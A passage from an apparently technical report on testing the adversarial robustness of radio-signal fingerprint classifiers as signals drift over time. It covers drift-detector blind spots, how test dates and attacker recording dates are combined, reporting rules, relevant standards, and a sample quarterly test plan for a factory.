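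The attack raised the error rates of all four tested receivers when the channel changed over time. The increases are in decibels, where 3 dB presumably means twice as many errors. With a signal 15 dB above the noise, error rates rose by 0.4 to 2.0 dB on a simple changing channel, and by 0.7 to 3.1 dB when the simulation included hardware distortion. The receiver that used meta-learning had the largest increase in both cases. On a more realistic channel model, the increase was larger for the same receiver without meta-learning (2.1 dB compared with 1.4 dB).

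Using 1,000 pilots instead of 200 reduced the effect of the attack by 0.1 to 0.7 dB, depending on the receiver. But pilots carry no message, and the increase would raise their share of the transmission from 0.4% to 2%. Wu and colleagues also found that even with more pilots, the poisoned meta-learning receiver did worse than the poisoned receiver without meta-learning.

Owfi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both retrain a network on perturbed pilots with correct labels. This helps in Owfi and colleagues' experiment because the signals the network labels afterwards are perturbed too. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker leaves the message alone, so retraining does harm by adapting the receiver to a disturbance that is no longer there. An attacker who knows that a classifier updates itself can therefore choose to attack only during updates. A classifier trained to learn a lot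 from five signals per class may be especially easy to mislead this way, though nobody seems to have tested that on a signal classifier.

### Changes that a drift detector misses

An operator can wait to update the classifier until a drift detector raises an alarm, which makes updates less frequent and gives attackers fewer opportunities. Most drift detectors compare the data in two time windows. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) shows which changes this comparison can't detect, even with unlimited data.

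Suppose a transmitter's signals alternate between a cold and a warm state, so that their distribution at time $t$ is

$$P_t = f(t)\,P_{\text{cold}} + \big(1-f(t)\big)\,P_{\text{warm}},$$

with $f(t)$ between 0 and 1. A detector that compares the last $l$ hours with the $l$ hours before them compares two averages of $f$. These averages are equal at all times exactly when $f(t)=f(t+l)$, that is, when the change repeats with period $l$. A detector with 24-hour windows will therefore never react to a daily temperature cycle, even if the cycle ruins a fingerprint classifier's accuracy every afternoon.

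Detectors with other window designs miss other changes. A detector that compares recent data with a fixed reference period misses a cycle whose average matches the reference. One whose reference period keeps growing misses changes that end before monitoring begins, as long as the signals then stay at the average of that first period. A detector that checks the data in separate blocks can miss any change within a block. Hinder and colleagues confirmed nearly all of these predictions in simulations. When they fed a repeating change to a detector with two sliding windows of matching length, the lowest p-value in a run was typically between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to trigger an alarm. A detector with a longer fixed reference period caught the same change in at least nine runs out of ten.

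Detectors that test each feature separately can also miss a change, because they ignore how features vary together. For example, a BPSK signal with phases at 45° and 225° has I and Q values that are both +0.7 or both −0.7. If the channel rotates the phase by 90°, I and Q have opposite signs, but each still takes the values +0.7 and −0.7 equally often. A detector that checks I and Q separately finds no difference, although every sample has moved and a classifier that relies on absolute phase could fail completely.

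A detector's blind spots can be useful when they hide harmless changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where consumption follows daily and weekly cycles. Their detector reacted to weekends when it used one-day windows, but with one-week windows it ignored them and mainly found the leak. The operator of a fingerprint classifier could choose a window length that hides a harmless daily cycle in the same way, but only after checking that the classifier works well throughout the cycle.

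If the cycle isn't harmless, the operator can run several detectors with different windows, so that a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. But each added detector takes computing time and adds false alarms, unless the operator makes all the detectors less sensitive. If alarms trigger updates, each false alarm uses up labels and gives an attacker another chance to interfere. Some detectors avoid the window problem by looking for any change within a single window instead of comparing two.

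## What should a robustness test of a deployed signal classifier assume?

A robustness test should assume an attacker with recent recordings and use test signals that arrived after the classifier's training data. It should also include an attacker with old recordings, because the difference between the two results measures how much an attacker gains by having recent recordings. No published radio study appears to have run such a test in full. Some of the rules for designing one are based on measurements, and others are inferences.

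### Three dates and 16 tests

We can divide a deployment into numbered periods. $R_{ikj}$ is the robust accuracy when the classifier's training data end in period $i$, the attacker's latest recordings come from period $k$, and the test signals arrive in period $j$. Holzinger and Colletti's drift matrix is indexed by model date and test date but does not include an attacker.

Nobody can record future signals, so neither $i$ nor $k$ can be later than $j$. That leaves $j^2$ combinations for test period $j$, and for four periods

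$$1^2+2^2+3^2+4^2 = 30 .$$

Testing against two attackers is enough for most purposes. One has recordings as recent as the test signals ($k=j$), and the other has recordings as old as the model ($k=i$). Four periods give ten pairs of model and test dates. The two attackers are the same in the four pairs where $i=j$, so 16 tests are needed rather than 20.

Testing against an up-to-date attacker estimates the worst case. Testing against an outdated one measures how well someone would do if they prepared when the model was new and then stopped recording. The difference $R_{iij}-R_{ijj}$ is how much the outdated attacker loses by not updating. If it is close to zero, an attacker can prepare once and wait. If it is large, the operator benefits from anything that makes new recordings harder to get.

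The 16 tests leave out an old attack on a new model. In this invented example, all the test signals come from April, and the entries are robust accuracies in per cent:

| Model trained in | Attacker's recordings from January | Attacker's recordings from April |
|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 31 |
| April | 70 | 52 |

Retraining raised robust accuracy by 21 percentage points against an attacker who also updates, but an operator who keeps reusing the January attack would conclude that the gain was 30 points. Running the first period's attack against each newly trained model measures how much of an apparent improvement comes from an outdated attack, and adds three tests to the 16.

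The date of the attacker's data matters for universal perturbations, surrogates and generators, but not for a white-box attack that computes a new perturbation from each test signal. The newest attack isn't always the strongest, as the spoofing simulation showed. A worst-case figure should therefore count a signal as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack tried.

### Rules for recording and reporting

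The basis for each rule differs, and much of the evidence comes from tests without an attack or from outside radio.

| Rule | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record all test signals after the training signals | A random split puts nearly identical signals in both parts | Measured under attack on network traffic, and without attack on radio |
| Keep each recording session whole, on one side of the split | The classifier may recognise the session instead of the device | Inference from radio experiments without attacks |
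| Use several receivers and locations, and reserve some for testing | The classifier may learn the receiver or the room | Measured on radio without attacks |
| Measure the perturbation's power at the receiver | The same transmit power arrives at different strengths | Simulated on radio |
| Recompute attacks against every updated model | An old attack can make a new model look safer than it is | Measured in malware detection; an inference for radio |
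| Report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy | Drift alone can lower robust accuracy | Follows from the definitions |
| Check that the perturbation survives preprocessing | The receiver may remove or distort it | Inference from Wi-Fi sensing and malware results |
| Compute uncertainty across sessions, not packets | Packets from one session share the same conditions | Inference |

On the first three rules, Zhang and colleagues go further than most radio researchers. They say researchers must always record training and test data on different days, and they advise against using similar environments for both when testing the effect of channel changes. They also recommend covering as many conditions as possible, such as fixed and moving devices, indoor and outdoor settings, and links with and without a line of sight. For receivers, they cite a simulation in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when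 the training and test receivers had different I/Q imbalances (mismatches between the two halves of the receiver). Researchers can already run some of these tests on public data. One LoRa collection uses 20 receivers of different quality, and WiSig has 41 receivers and four recording dates within a month.

The last rule can change a conclusion completely. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 packets in each of ten sessions and finds an average robust accuracy of 60%. Treating all 10,000 packets as independent gives a standard error of

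$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{10\,000}} \approx 0.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

and a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 point. But if the ten session averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is $10/\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ points. With only ten sessions, the interval is about ±7 points. Recording ten times as many packets per session would hardly narrow it, whereas more sessions would. To compare two attacks, the operator can run both on the same sessions and average the differences, which removes the variation that affects both equally.

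Preprocessing can make an attack fail even when the classifier is vulnerable. If a receiver rounds its samples, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack finds nothing even if a damaging perturbation exists. A tester can instead compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the rounding, then run the resulting perturbation through the real receiver processing. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes this technique in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* and notes that it defeated several defences that had only hidden their gradients.

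A test should also include random noise at the same received power as the perturbation, a comparison missing from the over-the-air drone experiment. If the noise causes as many errors as the perturbation, the classifier is vulnerable to interference in general, and making it resistant to crafted attacks won't fix that.

### The case for worst-case digital tests

Few attackers could mount a white-box attack directly on the input of a classifier in someone else's receiver. NIST still recommends white-box attacks for worst-case testing and for evaluating defences, because many published defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

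A further reason is that an attack can only reveal weaknesses, not prove that there are none. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers, point out that true robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier is correct for every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so testers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high. RobustBench runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images still classified correctly after the previous ones.

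RobustBench excludes classifiers that randomise their output or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks often fail on these even when the classifier isn't robust. A signal classifier that adjusts its own parameters to incoming signals raises the same difficulty. Its operator would need an attack designed for the adaptation step, and a good score against standard attacks would be weak evidence of robustness. RobustBench also uses fixed image sets, so it doesn't test how robustness changes over time.

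Digital tests are easy enough to repeat for every combination of dates. They also don't depend on the attacker's location, which the operator rarely knows in advance.

### The case for physical tests

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* contains the best evidence that digital tests can exaggerate the danger. The paper argues that nobody can compute a true worst-case attack over the air, because the gradient doesn't pass through a receiver's automatic gain control and synchronisation. The researchers therefore added the perturbations digitally, after preprocessing, and ran each attack twice, once without constraints and once with constraints that imitate a radio channel.

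The constraints spread the perturbation over neighbouring frequencies, as echoes do, smoothed it over time to match how fast a channel can change, and made it similar across antennas. For activity recognition, the average success rate of white-box attacks fell from 53.5% to 27.1% on laboratory recordings and from 75.4% to 19.3% on recordings from everyday environments. For attacks transferred from a surrogate model, it fell from 8.8% to 3.5% on the laboratory recordings and from 14.4% to 5.0% on the everyday ones. The constraints also made attacks slower to compute, which matters when an attacker has to react to a changing channel. In one case, the time per signal rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds.

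The 19.3% isn't an estimate of success over the air. The researchers didn't compare their constraints with real attack signals, and an attacker who has installed malware on the receiver can ignore the constraints. The unconstrained attacks also weren't always the worst case. For identifying people in everyday environments, adding the constraints raised the attacks' average success from 2.2% to 5.4%. A perfect unconstrained search would have done at least as well, because every constrained perturbation also lies within the unconstrained budget.

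Real attackers may not optimise their attacks. NIST cites a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing websites had marked as uncertain. About 100 were deliberate attempts at evasion, and these used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample may be unrepresentative, because an attack that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. The finding is still a good reason to test radio classifiers against replayed signals and plain noise as well as computed perturbations.

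A radio attacker normally can't query the model, so it doesn't fit NIST's definition of a black-box attacker, even though NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. It is closer to NIST's gray-box attacker, who has partial knowledge of the system. Gray-box attackers are often assumed to have data with the same distribution as the training data, but drift can make this false because the attacker's recordings may be older or newer than the operator's.

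A physical test includes the real channel, timing errors and receiver processing, but it covers only a few positions and one attacker's level of skill. If the attack succeeds, the operator knows that the threat is real, but if it fails, a better attack might still have worked. A digital test provides better evidence of safety when a strong attack fails even at generous power, but a successful digital attack may be impossible to reproduce over the air.

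An operator choosing between two classifiers, or deciding whether to release an update, should therefore rely mainly on the digital test. Physical tests are better for estimating how close an attacker would have to come and for deciding how much to spend on other protection, such as cryptographic authentication.

### Testing for drift without an attacker

Operators can look for some weaknesses before any later signals exist. *Building Trust in IQ-Based RF Deep Learning Models for Wireless Applications* (Trudeau and Chowdhury, 2025) presents AURA, an open-source tool that simulates changes in the signals of a trained classifier's original test set. It can add noise, shift the frequency, rotate the phase, weaken the signal as distance would, unbalance the I and Q components, or replace the signal with noise. It then measures the loss of accuracy and highlights the parts of the signal that most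 influenced the classifier's answer.

Trudeau and Chowdhury tested ORACLE, a fingerprint classifier, on recordings of six software-defined radios of the same model. ORACLE identified 99.7% of the unaltered signals correctly and remained accurate under phase rotations, small frequency shifts and slight I/Q imbalance, but it did badly when the signal's power changed. When they replaced the signal with random noise at the typical power of one radio, ORACLE attributed the noise to that radio. It had learned to rely on power, which changes whenever someone moves a device.

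This failure is also a security problem, since an attacker can produce noise at a chosen power without knowing anything about the classifier. Trudeau and Chowdhury retrained the network with an additional "noise" class, which reduced the misclassification of noise to less than 1%. This addresses the simplest attack, but the network could still use power to tell real transmitters apart. They don't report whether the retrained network is more robust to path loss.

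AURA contains no optimised attacks and no later recordings, so it can't replace tests at different dates. A good result also applies only to the ranges tested. In the ORACLE test, the frequency shift was at most 500 hertz, about 0.2 parts per million of a 2.4-gigahertz carrier, so a classifier that tolerates it could still fail after a larger shift. AURA is most useful for quickly ruling out a classifier before the operator spends months recording new data.

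### Official guidance on retesting

Current guidance supports retesting but contains no procedure for measuring how robustness changes with drift. The European security standard for AI systems, EN 304 223 (ETSI, 2025), requires ("shall") developers and operators to test a system before release and deployment. It recommends ("should") that developers treat a system as a new version after a major update and repeat the security tests.

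Operators should also check their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by drift, and monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security. None of the standard's maintenance provisions requires a new robustness test when the model stays the same but its surroundings change, as they usually do.

NIST warns that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, that new attacks can change the result, and that continued evaluation after deployment can help. This advice appears in its chapter on generative AI and concerns people who use prompts to get around a chatbot's restrictions, so applying it to signal classifiers is an inference, though a natural one. NIST also recommends measuring accuracy and robustness together for any new defence, which supports reporting both after an update.

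Mobile-network standards contain more about checking models in the field, but for tasks other than signal classification. In *38.300 v19.3.0*, 3GPP, the main standards body for mobile networks, describes AI functions for the radio link that choose antenna beams, predict the state of the channel and locate phones. In this specification, the base station monitors these functions or starts the monitoring, and decides how to respond to the results. A separate specification covers performance monitoring and alarms for the whole network, according to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025).

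3GPP has also discussed how to test AI functions that change after a phone is sold. One working document lists three options: repeat the official conformance test before an updated model reaches phones already in use, test whether monitoring detects and corrects a loss of performance, or store the inputs from the original test for use on later models. A status report for a later meeting gives the main choice as testing an update before activation or relying on monitoring. An earlier 3GPP draft proposes that each device always keep a fallback function that has passed the conformance test.

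Each option would have a weakness if used for a signal classifier. Stored inputs allow a fair comparison between an old model and a new one, but they can't reveal later drift because they all come from the original test date. Monitoring ordinary performance can miss a loss of robustness, as it would have at the unseen hospital in the image experiments. A fallback model's training data also becomes more out of date the longer the model is kept in reserve.

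### A test plan for a fingerprinting system

Suppose a factory uses an RF fingerprinting classifier to check the identity of 40 wireless sensors. The sensors are about 10 metres from the factory's three receivers, and the closest an attacker could set up a transmitter is at the fence, 50 metres away. The operator retrains the classifier every three months. These numbers are illustrative.

1. Each quarter, record 18 sessions on different days, restarting the sensors before each one. Use the first six for training, the next two for setting the decision threshold and the last ten for testing. Add a fourth receiver that records only test sessions.

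2. Place another receiver at the fence during the first eight sessions. Its recordings are the attacker's data, so the attacker has recent signals but none from the test sessions. Train the surrogate on these recordings.

3. Set the attack power from the geometry. With equal transmit powers and no obstacles, a signal from 50 metres arrives $20\log_{10}(50/10)\approx 14$ dB weaker than one from 10 metres. Test perturbations at −14 dB relative to the sensor's signal, and at −4 dB in case the attacker has ten times the power.

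4. Test a universal perturbation trained over random phases and time shifts, forged signals that copy a sensor's hardware flaws, replayed recordings, and noise at each sensor's usual power. Add every perturbation to the radio samples before preprocessing. Then run a white-box attack on each signal to estimate the worst case.

5. Run the attacks for the chosen combinations of dates. With the old attack on each new model included, this means one combination in the first quarter, then four, six and eight. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the result for random noise, with intervals across the ten test sessions.

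6. Decide in advance what counts as a pass. The operator might require the lower end of the 95% interval for robust accuracy to stay above 60% at −14 dB under the strongest attack.

7. Once a year, transmit the universal perturbation from the fence using a radio with its own clock. Choose the transmit power without looking at the receiver, then measure what arrives. Repeat the test with the previous year's waveform.

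Step 7 gives the attacker neither a shared clock nor a power level adjusted to suit the receiver, two advantages the attacker had in earlier over-the-air tests. Repeating the step with the old waveform tests how well an attack that has not been updated works after the channel changes.

Some events should trigger a retest before the next quarter:

| Event | Reason to retest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
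| A change to the model, preprocessing or threshold | Retraining on clean data can undo robustness | Measured in malware detection; ETSI recommends retesting after major updates |
| A new receiver | It can alter the fingerprint of every sensor | Measured on radio without attacks |
| New firmware on the sensors | Reloading firmware can change a fingerprint | Measured on software-defined radios; an inference for sensors |
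| A moved antenna, machine or wall | The channels of both the sensor and the attacker may change | Measured for clean accuracy; simulated for attacks |
| Clean accuracy outside its usual range between sessions | The signals may have moved towards the decision boundary | Inference |
| A new attack technique | Earlier results may no longer cover the worst case | Measured in malware detection; NIST gives similar advice for generative AI |

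The three-month interval is a guess, because no radio research has measured how quickly a defended classifier loses robustness. An operator who finds little change over the first year could test less often.

If a new model fails, the operator can return to the last one that passed, and ETSI recommends keeping a known good state for such cases. But that model passed its tests on older signals against an older attacker. The operator can test old models on current signals, as in step 5, to find out whether the fallback is still safe before needing it.
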